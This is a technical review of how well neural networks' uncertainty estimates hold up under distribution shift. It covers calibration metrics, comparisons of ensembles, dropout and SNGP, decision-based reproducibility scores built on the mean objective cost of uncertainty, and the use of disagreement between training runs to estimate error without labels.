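Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions into buckets by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across buckets, weighting each bucket by its share of the predictions. Overconfidence and underconfidence within the same bucket cancel. Suppose a model has 80% confidence on every photograph in a set, half taken by day and half at night. If it is right on all the daytime photographs and 60% of the nighttime ones, its ECE is zero, although its confidence is 20 points too high at night.

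Log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct label. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the probabilities and the outcome, where the correct label counts as 1 and the others as 0. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probabilities. ECE lacks this property, since the earlier forecast of a 30% chance of rain every day would score perfectly.

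Log loss depends heavily on rare, extreme mistakes. It is 4.6 when a model gives the correct label a probability of 1%, and 13.8 when the probability is one in a million. The Brier score, by contrast, barely penalizes a forecast that wrongly rules out a rare event. If a disease affects one person in 1,000, forecasting zero risk for everyone gives an average Brier score of 0.002000, and forecasting the correct risk gives 0.001998. The log loss of the zero forecast would be infinite. Both scores also combine accuracy with calibration, so a more accurate model can get a better score despite being more overconfident.

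Studies of OOD detection usually report the AUROC, the probability that a random OOD input receives a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 50%. The AUROC depends only on the order of the uncertainty values, so halving them all doesn't change it. It also doesn't account for how rare OOD inputs are, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. If one input in 1,000 is OOD, a detector that catches 95% of OOD inputs and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones raises more than 50 false alarms for each correct one.

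Another score is the error rate on the inputs that remain after rejecting a fixed share, such as the most uncertain 20%. A hospital might similarly refer difficult cases to a doctor, but it has to set its uncertainty threshold in advance, while a benchmark can rank all the test inputs before rejecting any. A threshold that rejects 20% of familiar inputs may reject 5% or 60% after the data shifts.

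Two runs can have the same value on any of these scores and still be uncertain about different inputs, just as two runs with the same accuracy can be wrong on different inputs.

### Calibration under increasing shift

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. They trained residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of severity. They also tested a model that predicts ad clicks, randomly replacing some of the category values in its inputs to simulate a changing market.

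The table gives ECE in percentage points across the shifted versions of each dataset. The worst-calibrated quarter of those versions had an ECE at or above the upper quartile.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median | ImageNet: upper quartile | Adverts: median | Adverts: upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax alone | 12.7 | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 | 9.7 | 13.5 |
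| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 | 11.3 | 14.9 |
| Dropout sampling | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 | 8.5 | 11.6 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 14.1 |

Good calibration on familiar data did not carry over to shifted data. Temperature scaling worked well on undamaged and slightly damaged photographs, but its expected calibration error (ECE) rose sharply with severity. On the advert data, it was worse than no scaling. Ensembles were the best calibrated on badly damaged photographs, though the gap between their confidence and accuracy also grew. On the adverts, their ECE was slightly higher than that of a single network.

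Ovadia and colleagues conclude that dropout consistently did better than temperature scaling. In their ImageNet results, dropout had the better ECE but the worse Brier score and log loss. The median Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.754 for dropout and 0.726 for temperature scaling. A user who cares about the quality of the whole prediction could reasonably prefer temperature scaling despite its worse ECE.

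The ranking also depended on the task. SVI was the least accurate method on familiar images of handwritten digits but had the best Brier score when the digits were heavily rotated or displaced. It was hard to train on larger problems and did very badly on the adverts. Only the ensemble's predictions consistently had higher entropy on newsgroup posts about topics absent from training than on familiar posts.

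In a harder test, models trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria received a mixture of those classes and 60 unknown ones. Even with the best method, an ensemble, fewer than 65% of the predictions with at least 90% confidence were correct. Any label the models gave an unknown bacterium was wrong, so rejecting low-confidence predictions still let many errors through.

### Distance-aware networks in images and driving scenes

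Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested SNGP and several related methods, which all need only one pass per prediction. SNGP usually detected inputs from another dataset better than softmax entropy did, but not always better than dropout. For networks trained on pictures of clothing, the AUROC for detecting handwritten digits was 73.2% with softmax entropy, 89.2% with SNGP and 95.8% with dropout. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting photographs of house numbers was 83.1% with softmax entropy and 85.3% with SNGP, a difference smaller than the variation between SNGP's training runs.

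Postels and colleagues also measured how well uncertainty separated right answers from wrong ones as the shift increased. To compute their score, rAULC, they sort predictions from most to least certain and compare the accuracy of the most certain ones with that of a random selection. The score is 0% for a random order and 100% if every right answer comes before every wrong one. They call this calibration, but the score depends only on the order, so a model could score 100% even if its stated probabilities were far too high.

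On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, SNGP scored 64.6%, about the same as dropout (65.5%) and an ensemble (60.6%). A more realistic test gave a different result. The researchers used a driving simulator to train models to label each pixel of a street scene as road, building, sky and so on. The training scenes were all set at midday. In the test scenes, the sun sank in small steps until it was just below the horizon.

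Softmax entropy scored 25.9%, SNGP 66.7% and dropout 91.2%, although all the methods had similar accuracy on familiar scenes. Dropout gave the best warning but needed more computing. With the sun at its lowest, every model tended to label the sky as a building, and the softmax model was the most confident in this error. The comparison left out ensembles because they need too much memory for this task.

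The results also cast doubt on the idea that SNGP succeeds because it preserves distances between inputs. If it did, enforcing this more strictly should make OOD inputs easier to detect, but Postels and colleagues found no evidence of that. They suspect the problem is the measure of distance, which compares images pixel by pixel. Moving a photograph slightly to the left changes many pixels even though it still shows the same thing.

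### Whether ensemble spread adds a separate warning

A common explanation for the success of ensembles is that their members agree on familiar inputs and diverge on OOD ones. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* with ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet. The test images included damaged photographs and newly collected ones, all from the same classes as the training data.

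Their main analysis measures the uncertainty of a prediction as

$$U(p) = 1 - \sum_k p_k^2$$

With this measure, an ensemble's uncertainty equals its members' average uncertainty plus the variance between their probabilities. In the earlier case of confident disagreement, the average uncertainty is 0.02 and the variance is 0.48, so the ensemble's uncertainty is 0.50.

The ensemble members' predictions varied more on shifted images, as the common explanation predicts. Abe and colleagues then compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. The variance was nearly the same for both, and any remaining difference was at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. The members disagreed more on shifted images because each member was less certain about them. In a separate test of exact Bayesian inference, however, the variance was higher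 on OOD data even after a similar adjustment.

The variance also equals the amount by which the ensemble's Brier score improves on the average score of its members. To test whether a larger single network improves predictions for the same images as an ensemble does, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one much wider network that had nearly the same overall Brier score. The two models' improvements on individual images had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar data and 0.76 on shifted data, about as high as between two comparable ensembles. They conclude that a suitable single network can provide the same benefits as an ensemble, and advise caution in using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

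This seems to conflict with Ovadia's experiments, in which networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated than ordinary ones under moderate or large shifts. But those larger networks were also no more accurate under shift, whereas Abe and colleagues compared models of equal performance. A larger network can replace an ensemble only if the extra size improves its predictions, and Abe and colleagues acknowledge that training such a network is not always easy. Ensembles remain just as useful to someone who already has several small networks.

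### Newer scientific and language models

Materials scientists use neural network potentials to estimate the energy of an arrangement of atoms in seconds rather than hours. *It's Time to Get Comfortable with Uncertainty in AI Model Training* (2025), an announcement from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, reports that some uncertainty methods for these models are overconfident even when the error is large. Researchers at the laboratory built a tool called SNAP to identify predictions outside the range of a model's training, and tested it with MACE, a general-purpose model for materials. The announcement is evidence that overconfidence occurs in this field, but it gives no error rates, so it doesn't show how much SNAP helps.

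*Reliability of Probabilistic Emulation of Physical Systems* (2026) tests models that imitate physics simulations and compares two training runs of each. The models predict a range of outcomes, and the paper measures their coverage, the share of cases in which the range contains the true outcome. For one type of model on one physical system, coverage missed its target by an average of 28 percentage points in the first run and 29 in the second. The predicted spread was only about 65% of the correct size in the first run and 63% in the second. Both runs were overconfident by nearly the same amount, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem.

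Results were less consistent in longer simulations, where a model repeatedly takes its own output as its next input, so small errors can move its inputs away from the training data. On one of the four systems, the same type of model had notably different coverage and error with the two seeds, although the single-step results had been close.

For language models, *SpanUQ* (2026) trains a small additional network, called a probe, to estimate the uncertainty of individual passages in a model's answer. Across five seeds, the average AUROC for separating uncertain passages from the rest ranged from 88.4% to 93.0% depending on the language model, with a standard deviation of at most 1.7 percentage points for each model. Only the probe changed between runs, so the experiment does not show the effect of retraining the language model. The seed comparison also has no separate result for unfamiliar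 questions, and probes with similar AUROC values may still give different uncertainty estimates for the same passage.

### Uncertainty and disagreement between runs

Bhojanapalli and colleagues' theorem about confidence gaps gives a reason to expect runs to disagree on uncertain inputs, because a small change in the probabilities can change the answer when the top two labels are nearly tied. But confident runs can also disagree. In the earlier linear classifier example, most runs were almost certain about a distant input but split evenly between the two labels.

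There is little direct evidence on whether uncertainty predicts disagreement between training runs on shifted data. Abe and colleagues came close to testing this with deep ensembles, whose members are separate runs. They found that variance between runs had the same relationship to the runs' average uncertainty on shifted images as on familiar ones. Runs should therefore disagree about as much on a shifted image as on a familiar image with the same average uncertainty. However, a user with one model sees only that model's uncertainty, not the average. The experiments also measured differences in probability rather than changes of label, and they used shifts that introduced no new classes.

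The evidence about single models comes from familiar data. In Prastalo and Jablonka's chemistry experiments, the 10% of molecules for which one model had the highest entropy contained about two to five times as many label flips as a random 10% would, but fewer than half of all flips.

Watson-Daniels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty identifies unstable predictions in ordinary networks and in SNGP. They measured the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at a probability of 50%. In SNGP, this uncertainty was on average a good indicator of which predictions differed between equally good models and which changed after a small data update. In ordinary networks, the relationship varied by dataset. SNGP's probabilities were a poor indicator of which predictions were unstable in an ordinary network.

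Although SNGP gave a better warning of disagreement between runs, its runs also disagreed more than those of the ordinary networks, possibly because small changes pushed its probabilities across the 50% threshold.

Two runs may also give different uncertainties for the same input. Prastalo and Jablonka measured this difference with the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which averaged from 0.38 to 1.12 across their nine datasets. It would be 0.44 if one run gave every molecule a probability of 90% and the other gave 50%. The dataset on the heat stability of porous crystals had the lowest divergence but the highest rate of label flips, which suggests that many of its predictions were close to 50%, where small changes alter the label. On the mutation dataset, which had the highest divergence, fewer labels flipped but the probabilities changed much more.

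How useful a model's uncertainty is under shift can depend on the training run. D'Amour and colleagues found two eye-disease models with nearly identical calibration on familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on a new one. Postels and colleagues found a similar effect across five trainings of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network. Accuracy on familiar images was 84.5 ± 0.2%, but the rAULC on noisy images was 43.4 ± 17.4%. Some of these networks must have ranked their errors much better than others, and it would have been almost impossible to tell which from their test accuracy.

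Averaging made the uncertainty more consistent in both studies. The variation in rAULC fell from ±17.4 points to ±3.2 with ensembles and ±0.8 with dropout sampling. In the chemistry experiments, bagging with five networks reduced the divergence between runs by a factor of six to nine.

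## Metrics that judge reproducibility by its effect on decisions

The disagreement rate gives every changed label the same weight, but some changes may matter much more than others to someone who has to act on a prediction. If two runs recommend different compounds and both would work, it doesn't matter which run a chemist follows. But if one of the compounds turns out to be toxic, choosing it could waste months of work. A metric based on decisions would weight each difference between runs by the harm it could cause and ignore harmless differences.

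### A proposal for scientific workflows

Pouchard and colleagues argue for a metric of this kind. They consider access to code and data too weak a test of reproducibility because it doesn't account for the randomness in training. They propose treating repeated training as a series of random draws. Each run may use a different training set, data split or set of random choices, and together the runs produce a distribution of predictions. The metric would describe the spread of that distribution, trace it to its causes and measure how much it harms the scientist's goal.

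One proposal is to use a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible models, and updates those probabilities as data arrive. The prior can include physical laws and expert judgement, which helps in fields with few measurements.

One example is a network that classifies X-ray scattering data. The measurements are noisy, the training data are heterogeneous, and data are expensive, so the training set is often small for the size of the network. The choice of architecture, hyperparameters and training algorithm adds more variation. A scientist with one such network wants to know which of these causes could have changed its answer. Better measurements may help if the main cause is noise, but averaging several runs may be cheaper if it is the random seed.

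Pouchard and colleagues acknowledge that the causes interact, so there may be no single correct way to divide the spread among them. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Bhojanapalli and colleagues, for example, the effect of fixing the data order depended on whether the starting weights were also fixed. Fixing the order alone made almost no difference to the disagreement, but once the starting weights were fixed too, it removed the disagreement that remained on a CPU.

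Pouchard and colleagues also consider networks that learn from synthetic data. A physics simulator generates examples with known answers, the network trains on them, and the scientist then applies it to real measurements, which may differ from the simulated ones. When the real answer can be measured, comparing it with the network's prediction shows how well the network transfers. But in tomography, the answer may be impossible to check. A simulator can compute the scan that a given structure would produce, and a network can learn from such examples to infer the structure from the scan. When the network is applied to a scan of a real sample, there may be no way to verify the structure it returns.

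A large spread between runs would be a reason not to rely on that structure. A small spread would be weaker evidence for relying on it, because all the runs learned from the same simulator and would share its errors. Repeating the training with different simulators could expose some of those errors.

In the preprint, Pouchard and colleagues also mention adaptive learning, in which a model takes in data absent from its original training set while scientists measure how reproducible its predictions are. This use is the closest to the problem of OOD inputs, but they name it only as a long-term possibility and don't describe a procedure. Neither the preprint nor the journal version, a perspective article in *Digital Discovery* (Pouchard, Reyes and colleagues, 2023), gives a formula for the proposed metric or computes a score, even for the X-ray network.

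### The mean objective cost of uncertainty

The most specific suggestion in the proposal is to build the metric on the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU), which Yoon, Qian and Dougherty (2013) introduced in *Quantifying the Objective Cost of Uncertainty in Complex Dynamical Systems*. MOCU is the extra cost that a decision-maker should expect to pay for not knowing which model is right. The calculation has four steps:

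1. List the possible models and give each model *m* a probability *p*<sub>m</sub>.
2. For each action *a* and each model *m*, write down the cost *C*(*a*, *m*) of taking that action if that model is true.
3. Find the action *a*\* with the lowest expected cost across all the models. This is the best choice for someone who doesn't know which model is true.
4. For each model, subtract the cost of the best action for that model, *a*<sub>m</sub>, from the cost of *a*\*, and average the differences.

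$$\mathrm{MOCU} = \sum_m p_m\left[C(a^*, m) - C(a_m, m)\right]$$

Suppose a laboratory can make a compound by route A or route B, and two models predict different costs in weeks of work.

| | Probability | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 3 |
| Model 2 | 0.4 | 6 | 2 |
| Expected cost | | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The laboratory should choose route B, at an expected cost of 2.6 weeks, even though model 1 is more likely and A is better under model 1. If the laboratory knew which model was true, it would choose A under model 1 and B under model 2, at an average cost of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4 weeks. MOCU is the difference, 1.2 weeks.

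Suppose instead that model 2 gives costs of 1 for A and 5 for B. The two models still give different costs for route B, but A is the better choice under both, so MOCU is zero. The entropy of the model probabilities is 0.97 bits in both cases because it does not depend on the costs.

*Quantifying the multi-objective cost of uncertainty* (Yoon, Qian and Dougherty, 2020) illustrates the same point with a choice between two aims. Each aim has a bowl-shaped cost curve, and the task is to find the point with the lowest weighted total cost. If both bowls have their lowest point at 5, the best point is 5 however steep they are, so uncertainty about their steepness doesn't affect the choice. If the lowest points are at 2 and 7 and the aims have equal weight, the best point is 5.75 when the second bowl is three times as steep as the first, and 3.25 when the first is three times as steep as the second,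 so not knowing the steepness can lead to a choice with a higher total cost.

Their larger example is a simplified model of the ten genes that control cell division in mammals. Each of the 35 links between genes either activates or suppresses its target. The researchers hid which of the two applied for one to eight links, then looked for a single link to block to keep the cell out of cancer-like states while limiting other harmful ones. They repeated this for 500 random choices of hidden links. Mean MOCU rose with the number of hidden links, and the median was always below the mean. Yoon and colleagues infer that a few links matter much more than the rest, so a laboratory with limited time should study those first.

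### Choosing experiments and labels

Researchers mostly use MOCU to decide what to measure next. They calculate the average MOCU that would remain after each possible experiment and choose the experiment with the lowest average. In the laboratory example, a test that identifies the right model 80% of the time would reduce expected MOCU from 1.2 to 0.56 weeks, so it would be worth doing if it took less than 0.64 weeks.

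*Neural Message Passing for Objective-Based Uncertainty Quantification and Optimal Experimental Design* (2022) applies the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU) to a group of oscillators, such as coupled pendulums, whose links are uncertain. Each experiment tests whether one pair synchronizes, and the aim is to reduce the effort needed to synchronize the whole group. In *Experimental Design via Generalized Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty*, Boluki, Qian and Dougherty (2018) show that Knowledge Gradient and Efficient Global Optimization, two older, established methods for choosing the next measurement, are special cases of a generalized form of MOCU.

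MOCU also applies to active learning, where an algorithm chooses which example a person should label next. Here the action is the label the classifier returns, and the loss is 1 if that label is wrong and 0 if it is right. MOCU is then the extra error rate from not knowing the true model.

*Uncertainty-Aware Active Learning for Optimal Bayesian Classifier* (Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a single input that ranges from −4 to 4. At 4, the possible models give class 1 a probability between about 59% and 99%. At 0, the range is only 40% to 60%. BALD, a method that selects the points whose labels would reveal most about the model, favors points near −4 and 4. Those labels cannot improve the classifier, because at each end the same class is more likely under every possible model. A method that reduces MOCU selects points near 0, where the more likely class is still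 in doubt.

Over 1,000 simulations, the MOCU approach did best at first but became inefficient after about 100 labels. Zhao and colleagues explain that it can get stuck because it looks only one step ahead. The laboratory example shows how. Let *p* be the probability of model 1. Choosing B costs 2 weeks too many if model 1 is true, and choosing A costs 4 too many if model 2 is true, so

$$\mathrm{MOCU}(p) = \begin{cases} 2p & \text{if } p \le 2/3 \quad \text{(choose B)} \\ 4(1-p) & \text{if } p > 2/3 \quad \text{(choose A)} \end{cases}$$

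A test that is right 55% of the time would move *p* from 0.60 to either 0.65 or 0.55. The laboratory would choose B in both cases, so the test has no expected benefit on its own, and a one-step method assigns it no value. But two such tests that both favoured model 1 would raise *p* to 0.69, and the laboratory would switch to A. If every available test is this weak, the one-step method rates them all equally and starts choosing at random. In one simulation by Zhao and colleagues, this happened after 22 labels.

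They curve the straight pieces of the MOCU function by replacing each input's contribution to MOCU, *K*, with (1 − *cK*)*K*, where *c* is a number above 0 and at most 1. A small change in the probabilities then has some value even if it doesn't change the label. They prove that, with two classes, this weighted version eventually finds the best classifier if there are finitely many possible models and inputs and the true model is among those considered. The proof does not extend to three or more classes, and they give a three-class example in which the method still gets stuck.

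A second paper, *Bayesian Active Learning by Soft Mean Objective Cost of Uncertainty* (Zhao, Dougherty and colleagues, 2021), replaces the sharp corners with a smooth curve. It proves the same kind of convergence for any number of classes, again assuming that the true model is in the set. A parameter *k* controls how closely the curve follows ordinary MOCU. In 500 simulations with one input, values of 10 and 100 did better in the long run than both BALD and ordinary MOCU. With *k* = 1 the method behaved much like BALD, and with *k* = 10,000 it slowed down as ordinary MOCU does. *Bayesian Estimate of Mean Proper Scores for Diversity-Enhanced Active Learning* (2023) criticises the weighted version because it also has a setting that must be chosen by hand.

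Pouchard and colleagues say that methods based on MOCU have outperformed traditional approaches. In the two papers by Zhao and colleagues, modified versions of MOCU did so in most tests, but only matched BALD on a simulated problem with three classes. Ordinary MOCU worked well at the start but often fell behind later. The classifiers were simple, such as logistic regression with 100 or 1,000 candidate settings. These experiments show that ignoring irrelevant uncertainty can reduce the number of labels needed, but they don't test whether MOCU predicts how much retraining a neural network would change a decision.

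### Turning MOCU into a reproducibility score

MOCU needs a further step before it can serve as a reproducibility score, because it assumes that the laboratory considers all the models and chooses the action that is the best compromise among them. Someone with a single trained model cannot do this and takes the action that is best according to that model.

Suppose that training returns model 1 in 60% of runs and model 2 in the rest, and that these are also the right probabilities for which model is true. A laboratory that follows a single run would choose A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, at an expected cost of 0.6 × 3.0 + 0.4 × 2.6 = 2.84 weeks. This divides into three parts:

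- 1.40 weeks would remain even if the laboratory knew the true model.
- 1.20 weeks come from not knowing it. This is MOCU.
- 0.24 weeks come from relying on one run instead of weighing all of them.

The last part is the closest to a loss from poor reproducibility. Fixing the seed so that every run returned model 2 would reduce it to zero, because the laboratory would always choose B. But if every run returned model 1, the laboratory would always choose A and lose 3.0 weeks on average. Its decisions would then be perfectly reproducible but worse than decisions based on a random run.

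The example also assumes that the share of runs that return a model equals the probability that the model is true. Pouchard and colleagues combine these two quantities when they describe repeated training in Bayesian terms, but the quantities can differ widely. In the earlier linear example, drawing the starting weights from a narrower range made the runs agree more closely without adding any evidence. If the probabilities in MOCU were the shares of runs, fixing the seed would reduce MOCU to zero although the laboratory had learned nothing, whereas MOCU stays at 1.2 if they represent what the laboratory has reason to believe. A usable metric would need both the probability that training returns each model and the probability that each model is true.

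Weighting differences by their effect on the decision in this way could still improve on counting them. Suppose that model 1 predicts 1.0 weeks for route A and 1.1 weeks for route B, and model 2 predicts the reverse. Two runs would recommend different routes 48% of the time, but MOCU would be only 0.04 weeks. Similarly, the top-ten lists in Prastalo and Jablonka's mutation dataset had little overlap, but a laboratory that needs any ten positives would lose little by following either list.

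### Dependence on the prior and the costs

Two laboratories with the same trained models can get different scores if they start from different priors. With the costs in the first example, MOCU is 1.2 weeks if model 1 has a probability of 0.6 and 0.4 weeks if it has a probability of 0.9. Yoon and colleagues suggest giving all models equal probability when nothing better is available, but the result then depends on whether similar models are listed separately. With two models, each has a probability of one half and MOCU is 1.0 weeks. If the list includes two nearly identical versions of model 2, the probability of model 1 drops to one third and MOCU falls to 0.67 weeks.

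A bad prior can harm active learning in practice. Zhao and colleagues tested it on predicting whether a student's knowledge was at least at a medium level. They used records of 403 students, divided into 16 groups by two of the students' features. When they set the prior in eight groups to favour the wrong answer, with an average probability of 71%, ordinary MOCU stopped improving. It did better than any other method when the prior in those groups favoured the right answer, or when all groups had a uniform prior.

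More data will usually correct a poor prior on familiar inputs, but on OOD inputs there may be no data to correct it, as with the second weight in the linear example, so the score could keep depending on the prior. One remedy is to calculate the score under several reasonable priors and report the range. A wide range would mean that the data are not enough to determine how reproducible the decision is.

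These metrics depend on the user's loss function by design, because they are meant to measure what matters to the user. *Loss-Driven Bayesian Active Learning* (2026) develops this idea for choosing data. One of its measures weights each squared error according to the true value, so a flood forecaster could give more weight to errors when water levels are high. If the loss used to evaluate the final predictions is already fixed, the paper recommends matching the weights to it.

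In exploratory science, the consequences of a wrong decision are often hard to quantify. A chemist may not know what a missed compound would have been worth, and people use public datasets for different aims. Yoon and colleagues handle several aims by calculating the mean objective cost of uncertainty (MOCU) for many possible weightings and averaging the results. This avoids choosing one weighting arbitrarily, but the average can be low even when uncertainty leads to much worse decisions for someone who cares about only one aim.

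### When the true model is not in the set

MOCU compares actions only under the models on the list. In the second laboratory example, route A takes 1 week under both models and MOCU is zero. Suppose the true model is a third one that is not on the list, under which A takes 20 weeks and B takes 2. The laboratory would choose A with no warning and lose 18 weeks. The same problem occurs in the earlier example of boats and cars, where a score calculated from the runs would be perfect even though they all share an error.

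This is a particular problem for OOD inputs, because the training data may contain no sign of the missing model. One partial remedy is to deliberately include less likely models. Giving the third model a probability of 5%, and reducing the other two in proportion, would raise MOCU from zero to 0.9 weeks. But someone has to think of the model first, and the 5% would come from judgement because the data provide no evidence about it.

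Leaving out the true model doesn't always cause problems. Zhao and colleagues note that none of the models in their real-data experiments was exactly true, but in a test on distinguishing similar printed letters, all the methods quickly approached the best available classifier. Because the test letters came from the same source as the training letters, this is only weak evidence that the methods would do as well under a distribution shift.

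The only direct way to detect errors that all runs share is to compare predictions with true answers, at least on a small sample of the new inputs. Pouchard and colleagues expect users to weigh reproducibility against accuracy, which would keep a perfect reproducibility score from being judged on its own. That works when accuracy on the new inputs can be measured, but their proposal is partly meant for cases where it can't.

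### Computing the metric for neural networks

The calculation becomes slow when there are many possible models, because it has to find the best action for each one. For the oscillators, *Neural Message Passing for Objective-Based Uncertainty Quantification and Optimal Experimental Design* describes a faster approach that ranks all experiments once at the start instead of recalculating MOCU after each result. *Resource-Constrained Optimal Experimental Design* (2020) replaces the full calculation with a faster approximation and refines it as measurements come in.

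For a neural network, each sampled model requires another training run, and a handful of runs can miss a rare but serious mistake. If one run in 50 leads to a disastrous action, there is an 82% chance that none of ten runs will, and the score will then leave out the harm. A larger sample would help, as would training methods that search for models that fit the data but recommend a different action. Teney and colleagues' penalty, which pushes networks to rely on different features, is a possible starting point.

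The work since 2023 described here uses decision costs to choose which data to label, and does not score reproducibility across repeated training runs. Testing the proposal would require training many networks, calculating the score for decisions on shifted inputs, and comparing it with the actual cost of those decisions. The chemistry datasets would suit this test because their true labels are available and a laboratory can price a wasted synthesis.

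## Using disagreement between models to estimate error without labels

Several methods try to estimate a model's error rate on new, unlabelled inputs from how often it disagrees with other models, since comparing models' predictions doesn't require the true answers.

Without an assumption about how the runs' mistakes overlap, disagreement gives only a lower bound on their error rate. When two runs disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. D'Amour's ResNet-50 runs disagreed on 50.9% of the ObjectNet images, which implies, without any labels, an average error rate of at least 25%, while the actual rate was 74%.

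### When the disagreement rate equals the error rate

On ordinary test data, the rate at which two models disagree is often nearly equal to their error rate. Nakkiran and Bansal reported this in 2020 for pairs of models trained on separate datasets. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found almost the same result for networks that share their training data and differ only in the random seed.

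One experiment used ResNet-18 networks trained on 10,000 of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Networks with different training data had an average error rate of 34.1% and a disagreement rate of 35.4%. When only the starting weights differed, the error rate was 33.7% and the disagreement rate 30.7%. When only the order of the data differed, the error rate was 33.5% and the disagreement rate 30.2%. Disagreement between networks that differed only by seed therefore underestimated the error by about three percentage points. Disagreement also followed the small changes in error caused by altering the network's width or other training settings.

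Jiang and colleagues explain the match with a theorem. For an input *x*, let *q*<sub>k</sub>(*x*) be the share of all possible runs that predict label *k*. These shares are class-wise calibrated if, among the inputs for which a share *q* of runs predict *k*, the label *k* is correct for a share *q*:

$$P\left(Y = k \mid q_k(X) = q\right) = q$$

If this holds for every label and every *q*, the expected disagreement rate equals the expected error rate. The theorem applies to any training procedure and any source of randomness, and to shifted inputs if the runs are calibrated on those inputs.

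For yes-or-no questions, the proof groups the inputs by how the runs vote. Take all the inputs on which 80% of runs predict "yes". Two independent runs disagree when the first predicts "yes" and the second "no", or the reverse, which has a probability of

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

Calibration means that "yes" is correct for 80% of these inputs. On those, 20% of runs are wrong, and on the other 20% of inputs, 80% of runs are wrong. The error rate is therefore 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32, the same as the disagreement rate. The two rates match in every such group, so they match overall. A second run can stand in for the true answers because, within each group, it gives each answer as often as that answer is correct.

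In this example, the two runs are both wrong on the same 16% of inputs, which is half of the 32% that each run gets wrong. When there are two labels and the runs are equally accurate, disagreement equals error exactly when the second run repeats half of the first run's mistakes. Runs that share more than half their mistakes disagree less often than each is wrong. For example, Bhojanapalli's ImageNet runs disagreed on only about 15% of images, although each was wrong on about 24%.

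A shift can make the error rate differ from the disagreement rate without changing the models' predictions. Suppose 80% of runs still predict "yes" on each input in a new group, but "yes" is now correct for only 30% of those inputs. The disagreement rate is still 32%, while the error rate is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8, or 62%.

The theorem is about averages over all runs, but in the experiments a single pair of runs usually gave a good estimate. This fits Jordan's finding that runs of the same recipe have almost equal true accuracy on familiar data. The estimate can be accurate even without calibration, because overconfidence on one group of inputs can cancel underconfidence on another.

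### Calibration fails on some shifts

Jiang and colleagues tested the equality under shift on PACS, a collection of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches that share seven classes. They started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, trained five pairs of models on each kind of picture and tested them on all four kinds. The table gives average rates, in per cent, for some of the shifts.

| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
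|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoons | Photographs | 13.6 | 13.3 |
| Cartoons | Art | 25.6 | 25.3 |
| Art | Sketches | 38.7 | 36.4 |
| Art | Cartoons | 32.3 | 25.2 |
| Sketches | Photographs | 52.0 | 29.1 |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2 | 21.0 |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8 | 25.0 |

Disagreement estimates the error to within about two points for the first three shifts, but underestimates it by 23 to 47 points for the last three. It can also rank shifts in the wrong order, since the photograph-trained networks disagree less on cartoons than the cartoon-trained networks do on art, but are wrong more than twice as often. The photograph-trained networks' disagreement on cartoons did give some warning, since it was higher than their 3.2% disagreement on new photographs.

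Jiang and colleagues also prove that the gap between the two rates cannot exceed a measure of calibration error that adds up the miscalibration for all the classes. For the cartoon-trained networks on art, this measure was 0.11, so the gap could be at most 11 percentage points. For the photograph-trained networks on cartoons, it was 1.07, which allows any gap. Calculating these limits required the labels of the test pictures.

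Kirsch and Gal's main objection, in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), is that the theorem applies only if the runs are calibrated on the new inputs, and checking this requires the labels that the method is supposed to replace. Someone who has those labels could count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a preprint of the criticism.

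Kirsch and Gal also give a shorter proof, which makes the theorem look less surprising. If *q*<sub>k</sub> is the share of runs that predict label *k* for an input, two random runs disagree on it with probability

$$1 - \sum_k q_k^2$$

Disagreement between runs has the same form as the uncertainty measure that Abe and colleagues applied to ensembles. It is the error rate the runs would have if their vote shares were the true probabilities. Disagreement is therefore an estimate of the ensemble's error, and if the ensemble is calibrated, that estimate is by definition correct on average.

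To test whether calibration can be assumed, they trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on CIFAR-10 and on CINIC-10, which adds downscaled ImageNet photographs of the same classes. They measured calibration error in three ways, starting with the images on which the networks disagreed least and gradually adding those with more disagreement. All three measures rose as these images were added, on both test sets, and all were markedly worse on CINIC-10. The same pattern appeared on ImageNet and PACS. Calibration was therefore worst on the inputs for which a user would most want an error estimate.

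The experiment weakens the theorem as an explanation more than it weakens disagreement as a practical signal. As more images were added, the error rate rose almost linearly with the disagreement rate, and the gap between them levelled off. Kirsch and Gal acknowledge this regularity and conclude that the calibration measures do not explain it. A user could still treat disagreement as a relative measure of error, but would need some labels to estimate the gap.

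### Agreement across many different models

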